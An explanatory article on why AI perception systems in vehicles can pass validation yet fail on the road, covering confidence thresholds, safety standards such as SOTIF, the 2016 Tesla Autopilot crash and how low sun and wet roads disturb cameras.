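# Why an AI perception system can pass every validation test and still fail on the road

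## What a perception system does and how it is validated

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that detects, classifies and locates what is around it. In a road vehicle, it consists of sensors (cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light) and software that turns their data into a description of the scene. Driverless taxis depend on that description, as does automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it detects an imminent collision. Before release, manufacturers put a perception system through a series of tests called validation gates, each with a pass mark the system must meet before moving on to the next.

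A perception system can pass every validation test and still miss a car or a pedestrian when the sun is low, the road is wet or a surface reflects light in an unusual way. This can happen even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes one safety standard for malfunctions and a separate one for shortcomings of this kind, which are called functional insufficiencies.

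### From light to brake command

Software for automated driving typically has four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides the perception of other road users into detection, tracking and prediction. A camera delivers many frames a second, and each frame goes through these stages in the same order.

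Light from the scene passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a chip that converts it into a value for each pixel. Car makers often choose high-dynamic-range sensors, which can record very bright and very dark areas in one image. An image signal processor then turns the raw values into a picture the software can use. *SoK* (2024), a study of the security of automotive cameras, points out that sunbeams, shadows and weather enter at the start of this chain and can affect every later stage.

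The picture goes to the detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score need not equal the real probability that an object is there. The software keeps the boxes that score above a fixed value, the confidence threshold, and drops the others, which in the usual design never reach the later stages.

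Tracking links the boxes from successive frames so that the system treats the car ahead as the same car in each. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should appear next and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A tracker can keep following an object through a short gap in the detections, but it needs detections to start a track.

Fusion adds data from the other sensors, at a stage that varies between designs. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector and the system merges the results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a racing car that works this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, fuses the data earlier. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned encoder that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over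 time before it outputs objects.

A perception system usually produces a world model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes this model as a list of the road users and other movable things around the vehicle. The planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the control software turns these into steering and braking. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), the planner only decides whether to brake.

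A vehicle does not always brake at once, even when it tracks an obstacle correctly. A needless emergency stop can cause an accident, so some designers make the brake wait until several consecutive sensor scans agree. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows, in simulations of a last-resort brake for automated vehicles, that waiting can lead to missed collisions. When a vehicle ahead slowed down, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts. When something crossed the vehicle's path, the system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or about 76 per cent, and raised a false alarm in about 1 per cent of the harmless trials. The designers accept the missed crossings because they expect the main driving system to deal with any crossing that stays visible for several scans.

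Stratil and colleagues note that in a chain of separate modules, a detection error carries through to tracking and prediction. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, which learns to plan a path directly from sensor data. Such a system does not have to produce an explicit list of objects, so testers lose the intermediate result they would otherwise check.

### What the sensors measure, and who is driving

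A camera records brightness and colour, so software can read signs, traffic lights and brake lights from the image, but it has to work out distances. Radar sends out radio waves and measures range and speed from the echoes. Lidar sends out laser light and builds a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Select the Right Combination of Sensors to Match Application Needs* (2026), no single technology combines geometric accuracy, scene understanding and robustness to weather. Waymo (2026) fits all three kinds of sensor to its sixth-generation vehicles and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. Many privately owned cars have fewer kinds of sensor.

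How much a missed object matters depends on who is driving. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference, defines six levels of automation, 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists and the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, and the driver takes over when those conditions end. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which its makers designed it. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls outside this scheme because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driver's role.

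Level 2 functions have been on sale since the mid-2010s, while Level 4 vehicles run mainly as taxis in some American cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). When the detector misses something, a person in a car with driver assistance may still see it, but a driverless car has only its own sensors and software to rely on.

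### Precision, recall and the confidence threshold

A detector can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive, or ghost object). Engineers measure these errors with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that correspond to real objects.

Suppose that a recorded test drive contains 100 vehicles. The developers run one detector over the recording with three different confidence thresholds and obtain these invented figures:

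| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | Ghost objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/82 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 24 | 96/100 = 0.96 | 96/120 = 0.80 |

All three rows use the same network. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, which adds both correct detections of real vehicles and false detections. Developers therefore have to decide whether missed vehicles or false detections are more acceptable.

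*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) shows this choice in a working design, in which the camera must confirm an obstacle before the car brakes. A threshold of 0.080 on the system's own scale gave the better balance between the two measures, but the researchers chose 0.025. Over 317 cases this gave a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.664, so the system missed almost nothing, but about one confirmation in three was false. In the 92 evening cases, recall rose to 1.000 but precision fell to 0.269, because street lighting and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The evening recall is less reliable than it looks because it is based on no more than 24 real obstacles, given that only 27 per cent of at most 92 confirmations were correct.

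Developers also tend to fix the threshold before the detector is used in new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies in which researchers tuned thresholds once, on validation data of the same kind as the training data, then kept them for test data of a different kind. A recall figure applies only to the threshold and set of images used to measure it.

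### The validation gates

Hoss and colleagues divide a perception test into four parts. The criterion is the statement testers want to check, for instance that the system reports a stopped car early enough to brake. The metric is the quantity they measure to check it, such as the distance at which the car first appears in the world model. The scenario is the set of test conditions, such as a wet road by day at 80 km/h. The reference is the data they treat as true when judging the system's output, often from a second, more accurate measuring system.

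Manufacturers usually begin with held-out data, which are recordings they kept out of training. They replay these through the detector and compare its boxes with the reference. The test is inexpensive, and they can repeat it exactly for every new software version. However, the recording cannot react to what the software does. If the software would have braked earlier than the recorded car did, the images that follow stay the same.

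Simulation removes this limit, because the simulated scene responds to what the vehicle does. Engineers may run the software alone or connect it to the real computing hardware. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of virtual driving and now generates artificial camera and lidar images for it. Its engineers can vary conditions such as weather and time of day. Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2021, still considered real-world tests pivotal, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that simulators struggle to reproduce. Simulators have improved a great deal since then, but manufacturers have kept the physical tests.

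At a proving ground, the complete vehicle drives on a closed course, often towards a soft dummy shaped like a car or a pedestrian. The camera now captures real light through a real lens. Engineers control speeds and positions and can repeat a run many times, but they have little control over sunlight and weather. On public roads, they lose most of the control they had on the closed course. A trained test driver usually sits behind the wheel, and the vehicle encounters whatever road and seasonal conditions occur, including scenes nobody thought to script. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the three basic types of system-level testing, supplemented by component and subsystem tests.

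The last step in validation is the decision to release the system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to make this decision. One compares the system with a reference driver in scripted conflicts. Another compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a human benchmark, and several assess the rigour of the process itself. No criterion is sufficient alone. The company's safety board can also approve a release but restrict the weather in which it operates, cap the fleet's mileage or introduce the software in stages. The paper gives no numerical targets, so a reader cannot tell how strict the criteria are.

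Other companies may decide differently. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no standardised way to evaluate the safety of Level 2 to Level 4 systems. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved regulations for self-driving vehicles that require manufacturers to show validation through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. The rules for vehicle approval are not yet binding. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the contracting parties have six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than one-fifth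 of them do.

### From "passed" to "safe in the field"

Suppose a car has passed all five gates with a threshold of 0.3 and a recall of 0.96, as in the last row of the table. On a winter afternoon, it drives towards a low sun on a wet road. Another vehicle has stopped ahead in the same lane, beside a bright reflection on the road.

The lens is clean, the image sensor meets its specifications, and the detector runs exactly the software that passed validation. The detector proposes a box around the stopped vehicle with a score of 0.2, so the software discards the box. The tracker then has nothing to follow, and the other sensors do not make up for the missed detection. The planner receives a list of objects with none in the lane, so the car does not brake.

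The manufacturer had reasons to expect a better outcome. It had inferred from "the system passed" that "the system is safe in the field", and that inference needs four premises:

1. A detector that does well in tested conditions does nearly as well in similar untested ones. The car may never have met this exact scene during testing, so its good results have to carry over from other wet roads and other low suns.

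2. The tests include the conditions that matter. Someone must have thought of a low sun over a wet road and put it into a test, or a test vehicle must have come across it by chance.

3. The scores rest on enough independent cases in each condition. A recall of 0.96 over 100 vehicles leaves open how many of the 100 stood in front of a low sun, and whether those were separate encounters or successive frames of a single one.

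4. If something still goes wrong, the system or its driver notices in time. The software might recognise that its camera has become unreliable and switch the function off. This is one of the reactions that Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, observed when they degraded a vehicle's sensors on purpose; in other cases the function performed worse or carried on unaffected. Otherwise the driver has to see the stopped vehicle and brake, and a driverless car has no driver on board to do so.

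## Failure without a coding error

An engineer who took the car apart after its failure that winter afternoon would find nothing to repair. The industry has one standard for malfunctions, such as broken parts and programming mistakes, and another for functional insufficiencies, such as this failure.

### Two standards

ISO 26262, a series of international standards first published in 2011, deals with functional safety. It covers malfunctions, in which a system departs from its intended function because an electronic part fails or a developer makes a mistake in the design or the code. The series assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the vocabulary of the first edition, excludes from its scope "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it.

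ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers hazards due to functional insufficiencies. Engineers shorten the title to SOTIF, which the standard defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards. The standard applies to emergency braking and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, but not to cyberattacks or to functions that manufacturers already have trusted methods to test, such as airbags.

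A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour because it is incomplete or otherwise inadequate. It can concern the whole vehicle or a single component. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles. Its designers never specified that parked vehicles can hide people, so the car drives too fast to stop in time when a pedestrian steps out.

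A component has a *performance insufficiency* when a limit on its technical capability contributes to hazardous behaviour. A camera-based detector has one if it misses objects in heavy fog because they hardly stand out from the background.

Neither kind has any effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), by Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, reproduces the definition of a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing either to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse. A driver who looks away when the system needs supervision commits indirect misuse, which makes the system's wrong behaviour harder to control but does not cause it. Switching on a motorway function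 in a city is direct misuse, and can itself be a triggering condition.

ISO calls a weakness only a "potential functional insufficiency" until engineers have established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse.

### From a low sun to a collision

The detector in the example gives low scores to vehicles beside bright reflections. This weakness is present on every drive, but on most days it makes no difference. On the winter afternoon, the low sun, the wet road and the stopped vehicle next to the reflection together form the triggering condition, and the software discards the box around the vehicle.

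ISO calls the wrong output of a single component an *output insufficiency*. It may do no damage by itself. For example, if the radar had reported the stopped vehicle, the fusion software might have kept it in the list of objects. Here no other sensor makes up for the error, so it affects the whole vehicle and leads to the hazardous behaviour, which is that the car drives on when it should brake.

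Hazardous behaviour does not always end in harm. A car that fails to brake for a vehicle in the next lane will pass it safely. The behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. The hazard becomes a hazardous event only in a scenario where it can do harm, such as when a stopped vehicle is directly ahead. Even then, the driver may brake or the other vehicle may move off. Harm follows if nobody gains control of the event in time.

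With driver assistance, two insufficiencies usually have to coincide to cause harm. ISO's example is a Level 2 motorway function with a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the sensing software produce a wrong path for the car, while a second prevents the camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. If either condition is absent, or if the driver is paying attention, the car may well avoid harm.

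This makes the failure hard to find by testing. A test with a low sun but no vehicle beside the reflection does not trigger the insufficiency, so the system passes.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas, shown here with invented examples for a system that must detect a stopped car.

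| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dry road at noon; the system detects the car in every test | Heavy fog; engineers have seen the detector miss the car |
| Unknown | A kayak on the car's roof; nobody has tested this, but the system would detect the car | A sun reflection beside the car on a wet road; nobody has tested this, and the system would miss the car |

Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios directly, for example by improving the detector, adding a sensor or stopping the function from running in fog. Unknown hazardous scenarios are more difficult because nobody can list them. Analysis and test driving reveal some of them. For the rest, van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that the manufacturer has to show that the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptably low. It can measure this against an acceptance criterion derived from traffic statistics,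 such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres.

The classification therefore describes the developers' knowledge as well as the system. A scenario can be familiar to one company and unknown to another, and a scenario the developers file as "known, not hazardous" may belong in a different area if they tested it only a few times. The 2022 standard also added a clause on the period after release, when customers' cars start to meet scenarios the developers did not think of.

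ISO's catalogue lists the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as "to be revised", and BSI lists the identical British edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as "Current, Under Review". The first edition remains in force until a second replaces it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 21448 already covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, but developers need more detailed guidance for components that learn from data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, provides some of it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

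ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as a construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Under this definition, a trained detector is an AI model, but a program that brakes according to fixed rules is not. Nolte and colleagues prefer this definition to the broader one in the European Union's AI Act, which could cover almost any complex program.

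The main addition concerns data. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component and then for the dataset, and link the two so that an assessor can trace either one to the other. In the example of the parked vehicles, Nolte and colleagues conclude that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a component that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. One of its illustrative requirements is that the component's accuracy may differ by no more than 2 per cent between wet and dry roads. To meet it, a team would have to measure accuracy on wet roads separately, because an overall average could hide a difference.

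ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset, monitoring of the component in use, and a new approval before a modified AI system goes back into operation.

The specification relies on an existing safety analysis of the whole vehicle, but Nolte and colleagues point out that it gives no method for using that analysis to set a figure for the detector. A manufacturer may know how many collisions per million kilometres it can accept and still not know whether the detector needs a recall of 0.96 or 0.999. They also argue that much of the difficulty has little to do with AI. If the requirements don't mention hidden pedestrians, a hand-written program will fail to allow for them too.

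### Five cases on the boundary

The definitions look clear, but real failures often fit more than one of them. The table applies them to five cases.

| Case | Most natural classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cracked camera lens | Malfunction | The part no longer meets its design |
| An arithmetic bug in the exposure control | Malfunction | The code departs from its specification |
| A detector trained on too few images with glare | Performance insufficiency | The code is correct, but the detector's ability is limited |
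| Mislabelled training data | Open to dispute | Somebody made a mistake, but no code is wrong |
| A requirement that never mentions flooded roads | Insufficiency of specification | The system does what the specification asks, and the specification has a gap |

Engineers could disagree about how to classify what happens after the lens cracks. If the software keeps using the distorted picture because nobody required it to recognise damage, the specification also has a gap. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that SOTIF can include how a system responds to a failure. ISO lists a windscreen's optical properties among the things that can matter for a camera's SOTIF, so distortion from an intact windscreen would be an insufficiency, whereas a chip is damage.

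The exposure bug can be very hard to tell from an insufficiency. If a number in the program overflows only when the scene is extremely bright, the camera fails in the same way whenever the sun is low, as a poorly trained detector might. To find out which it is, engineers have to compare the code with its specification. If the code correctly implements a wrong formula from the specification, the failure is an insufficiency of specification.

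Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a scheme from ISO 21448 (SOTIF) that allows for this overlap. Sporadic problems without a clear causal link fall under ISO 26262 alone. Repeatable problems with an identifiable cause fall under SOTIF if the cause is the specification of the vehicle's behaviour, and under both standards if the cause is how engineers implemented that behaviour.

How to classify the glare case depends on what the developers asked for. If they required 10,000 images with glare and the data team delivered 500, an assessor could call this an ordinary development error. If no requirement mentioned glare, the dataset specification was insufficient. Either way, the detector performs poorly when the sun is low. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, the ISO 26262 term for errors built in during development, but it covers them in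 a separate standard because they need different measures.

Mislabelled data is the case most likely to divide experts. One engineer could say that a wrong label, like a wrong constant in a program, is an identifiable mistake that somebody should have caught. Another could answer that any large dataset contains some wrong labels, that the network learned correctly from the data it received, and that only the resulting performance matters. The first engineer would look for the fault in the development process and the second in the detector's test results. The test results may not reveal the fault if the people who labelled the training data also labelled the test data under the same instructions, because the detector then scores well by repeating their mistakes. The dataset analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a reason to check the labels whichever view they take.

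The flooded road seems simpler, and Waymo's recall over flooded roads shows that the problem occurs in practice. If a manufacturer excluded floods from the operational design domain, the specification would still have to include some way for the vehicle to recognise a flood and stay out of it.

### Parts that need only ordinary quality management

The division between the two standards can also mislead the companies that use them. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales: severity (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards that fall below A are rated "QM", for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

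Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that many engineers take a QM rating to mean a part cannot cause a safety problem, and so leave the part out of the SOTIF analysis. Their example is the hands-off function mentioned above. A car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

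The researchers rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM under ISO 26262. That result depends on the low exposure, since the same hazard at E4 would receive level B. It also relies on the driver to judge whether the road is suitable, although a driver may not know the conditions for hands-off driving, and the car has just offered the function. The SOTIF assessment uses the same severity and controllability ratings but does not use exposure to screen hazards out. Because both ratings are above zero, the developers must assess the remaining risk.

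The argument is logically sound, because a rating for malfunctions is of little use in judging a part that works as designed. It does not show how often QM-rated parts contribute to crashes, because the researchers constructed the case and assumed that the remaining risk is too high. They are also criticizing a common misreading of ISO 21448, which contains no exemption for QM-rated parts.

### The 2016 Florida crash

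On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's lanes. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

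The best-known explanation, quoted in part in BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*, is that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. This would make poor contrast the triggering condition, but there is little evidence for it. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), from the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, places the sun high in the sky and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem. A white trailer can still be hard to make out without glare, but the images investigators recovered from the car's camera did not show the crash, so nobody can check whether this one was.

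The system's design explains why it did not react, even without considering the sky. *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a braking system that acted only when camera and radar agreed. The camera's chip recognised vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer was not a true target. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The truck was crossing from the side, so it fit neither the camera's dataset nor the radar's design.

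With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera could not classify, if both sensors detected it. But the NTSB found no sign in the car's data that the car had detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object.

NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a target that crossed its path. The agency also asked a dozen manufacturers about their systems, and none had designed the automatic braking in its cars up to model year 2016 to respond to crossing traffic. A research project sponsored by NHTSA had already reported in 2011 that braking systems usually recognised crossing vehicles very late or not at all. The industry had left drivers to handle what ISO 21448, a later standard, would call a known hazardous scenario.

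NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017. It identified no defect in design or performance, and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. The braking system was not expected to handle crossing collisions, and its capabilities were in line with the rest of the industry. Autopilot required the driver's full attention, and the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. The agency added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety-related defect existed.

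The NTSB agreed that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", but it was more critical of the design. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said the design contributed by allowing the driver to disengage for long periods. During the 37 minutes of the trip when Autopilot was active, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, where no traffic crosses, but the software let drivers use it on other roads, including this one.

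The crash closely resembles ISO's example with two insufficiencies. The sensing system did not recognise a crossing truck, and the monitoring system did not keep the driver attentive. Whether the first was an insufficiency of specification depends on the function being considered. Emergency braking for rear-end collisions is a reasonable function even if it ignores crossing traffic, but a system that steers and controls speed on a road with crossings needs something or someone to watch for crossing traffic.

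### Insufficiency or defect

Critics can object that "functional insufficiency" is a euphemism for a defect. If a car drives under a truck in clear weather, its buyer is unlikely to be reassured that it performed as designed. The term may even benefit manufacturers that design narrowly, since the fewer things a system is supposed to detect, the fewer it can be faulted for missing. Critics can make a similar complaint about NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers, which cannot reveal a weakness that the whole industry shares.

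The engineering cause of a failure is usually treated as a separate question from whether the product is legally defective. Engineers ask what went wrong so that they can choose a remedy. A bug calls for corrected code, while an insufficiency may call for new training data, another sensor or limits on where the function can be used. Regulators ask whether the product poses an unreasonable safety risk, which it can even if every part works as designed.

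NHTSA's own report supports this reply. It cites a 1975 court ruling that a risk from an owner's misuse may be a safety-related defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It also reminds manufacturers that drivers do not always read the manual, and that they must design with inattentive drivers in mind. In 2017 the agency was satisfied that Tesla had dealt with foreseeable misuse.

NHTSA later took a different view. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla went under the side of a semitrailer and lost its roof in the same way. When NHTSA closed a subsequent investigation of Autopilot, it concluded that in certain circumstances the system's controls and warnings were insufficient for a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision. By then,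 Tesla had reached a similar conclusion in a Defect Information Report, which manufacturers use to notify the agency of a defect, and had recalled all vehicles equipped with Autopilot. The recall concerned controls that did too little to prevent misuse, so an insufficiency in the engineering sense had led to a recall under defect law.

The objection still has some force, because people can easily read "no defect identified" as "safe", even though NHTSA had expressly ruled out that reading. The agency also opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy was effective.

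## How low sun, wet roads and reflections disturb sensors

The failure in the running example required a low sun, a wet road and a stopped vehicle beside a reflection. These conditions act on sensors through ordinary physics, so they affect even a camera, lidar or radar in perfect condition. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) describes the effects on each type of sensor. It divides what a sensor receives into noise, the signal from the object the car has to detect, and unwanted signals from everything else. A *perception disturbance* weakens the object's signal or strengthens the noise and unwanted signals until the object no longer stands out.

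### Low sun in the camera

Each pixel of an image sensor collects electric charge while light falls on it, up to a limit called the full-well capacity. A sensor's dynamic range is usually this limit divided by the noise, as the trade magazine Electronic Design explains. Engineers give it in decibels:

dynamic range in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (brightest ÷ darkest light the sensor can record)

A dynamic range of 60 dB is a brightness ratio of 1,000 to 1, and every further 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. *ISETHDR* (2025), a collection of simulated driving scenes, notes that headlights and street lights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them. That is 100 dB, more than most sensors can capture in a single shot. A low sun in the picture can widen the range further.

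A full, or saturated, pixel outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives. If a white van and the glare behind it both saturate the camera's pixels, they appear as the same white and the edge between them disappears.

The camera adjusts its exposure to prevent this. In the Japanese association's model, a pixel's value is the brightness of the scene multiplied by the exposure time, the gain (electronic amplification) and some constants. The camera sets the time and gain from the average brightness of the previous frame, so it is always at least one frame late when the light changes suddenly, for example at the end of a tunnel.

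The correction also darkens the parts of the image outside the glare. Suppose the camera aims for an average pixel value of 10 per cent of the maximum, and glare saturates 5 per cent of the pixels. Those pixels alone contribute 5 of the 10 points, so the remaining 95 per cent of the image has to average 5 ÷ 0.95 = 5.3 per cent, about half its usual brightness. If glare saturates 8 per cent of the pixels, the rest drops to 2 ÷ 0.92 = 2.2 per cent. Real cameras reduce this darkening by giving some parts of the image more weight or by combining exposures, but they don't eliminate it.

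A vehicle between the camera and the sun already looks dark because the camera sees its unlit side. The shorter exposure turns it into a silhouette, and details such as the number plate and the rear window fade. Its shadow points towards the camera. A vehicle 1.5 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long when the sun is 8 degrees above the horizon, and 43 m long at 2 degrees. The Japanese framework lists shadows from guardrails and noise barriers as a cause of false detections and position errors.

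#### Veiling glare

Some sunlight reaches a camera's image sensor as stray light, which *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing* (2023) defines as any light that arrives by a route other than the designed one. Stray light can form phantom objects or spread over part of the picture as a haze called *veiling glare*. Reflections between the lens elements are a common cause. A car's camera is usually mounted behind the windscreen, and Ansys' *External Stray Light Analysis for Automotive Windshields* describes how sunlight reflecting within the laminated glass can add ghost images and more haze.

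The haze adds light to bright and dark areas alike, which reduces contrast. Suppose one pixel receives 100 units of light from the road and another receives 50 from the dark rear of a vehicle, so the vehicle looks half as bright as the road. If scattered sunlight adds 400 units to both, the pixels receive 500 and 450, and the vehicle looks only 10% darker than the road. According to *ISETHDR*, flare can hide a pedestrian in front of a bright light in this way.

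The sun can cause glare even when it is outside the camera's view. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) examines a fixed camera that watches the area behind a reversing truck, and notes that light arriving at an oblique angle, from near the edge of the view or just outside it, is often the most likely to cause glare. The effect depends on the lens design and coatings, and the researchers conclude that a simulated environment cannot reproduce it reliably. They ran low-sun tests in a simulator with the sun at 6 degrees and on a scale model truck with the sun at 9 degrees.

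Glare can also make a sensor's data sheet misleading. Imatest's *Making Dynamic Range Measurements Robust Against Flare Light* puts the dynamic range of recent sensors at up to 150 dB, or about 30 million to 1, but says that complete cameras do worse, mainly because of stray light. *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement* (Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi, 2024) also found, from measurements, that scattering in the lens was the main limit, and that the range a camera achieved depended on where the bright and dark areas lay in the scene. A car maker therefore cannot predict from a single decibel figure how the camera will perform with the sun in a particular place.

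### The wet road as a mirror

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions. A film of water fills the hollows and gives the road a smooth surface, which reflects part of the light like a mirror. The rest enters the water and reaches the asphalt.

A mirror reflects light at the angle at which it arrives. If the sun stands at an angle *e* above the horizon, its reflected rays rise from the road at the same angle. They reach a camera at height *h* from a point at this distance ahead:

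distance = *h* ÷ tan *e*

For a camera 1.4 m above the water, the sun's reflection appears about 10 m away when the sun is 8 degrees above the horizon (1.4 ÷ tan 8°) and about 40 m away when it is at 2 degrees (1.4 ÷ tan 2°).

Fresnel's equations give the share of light that the surface reflects. They use the angle of incidence θ, measured from the vertical (90° − *e*), and the refractive index of water, *n* = 1.33. The light bends to an angle θₜ in the water, where sin θₜ = sin θ ÷ *n*. The equations treat the two polarisations of light separately:

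Horizontal: R = [(cos θ − *n* cos θₜ) ÷ (cos θ + *n* cos θₜ)]²

Vertical: R = [(*n* cos θ − cos θₜ) ÷ (*n* cos θ + cos θₜ)]²

Direct sunlight contains both polarisations in equal parts, so its reflectance is the average of theirs. At 8 degrees the two reflectances are 53 and 32 per cent, which average 43 per cent.

| Height of the sun | Distance of its mirror image | Light reflected |
|---|---|---|
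| 90° | Directly below the camera | 2% |
| 45° | 1.4 m | 3% |
| 15° | 5 m | 21% |
| 8° | 10 m | 43% |
| 2° | 40 m | 80% |

When the sun is high, its reflection in a wet road is faint, and the car's bonnet usually hides it from the camera. As the sun sinks, the reflection gets much brighter and moves to the part of the road where the software looks for other vehicles. When the sun is 2 degrees above the horizon, a camera facing it also sees a reflection four-fifths as bright, and both scatter light inside the lens.

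The calculation assumes a level road under a continuous film of still, clean water. It treats the sun as a point, although its disc is about half a degree wide. When the sun is 2 degrees above the horizon, that width spreads the reflection over about 10 m of road, from 36 to 46 m ahead. Wind, tyres and coarse asphalt break up the water's surface, so a real reflection is usually a long, uneven streak whose brightest parts are weaker than the values in the table. A merely damp road has no continuous film and reflects much less. The figures give the reflection's strength relative to the direct sun at the same moment, and the air dims the sun when it is near the horizon.

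#### Markings and upside-down vehicles

A painted line is visible because it scatters more light than the asphalt. On a wet road, the mirror reflection adds light to both, so the line loses contrast, as a vehicle does behind veiling glare. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), which adds such effects to simulated scenes, describes sun reflections that hide the markings completely and affect white and dashed lines most. At night, water also covers the glass beads in road paint that reflect headlight beams back to the driver, so more of the light bounces forward, away from the car.

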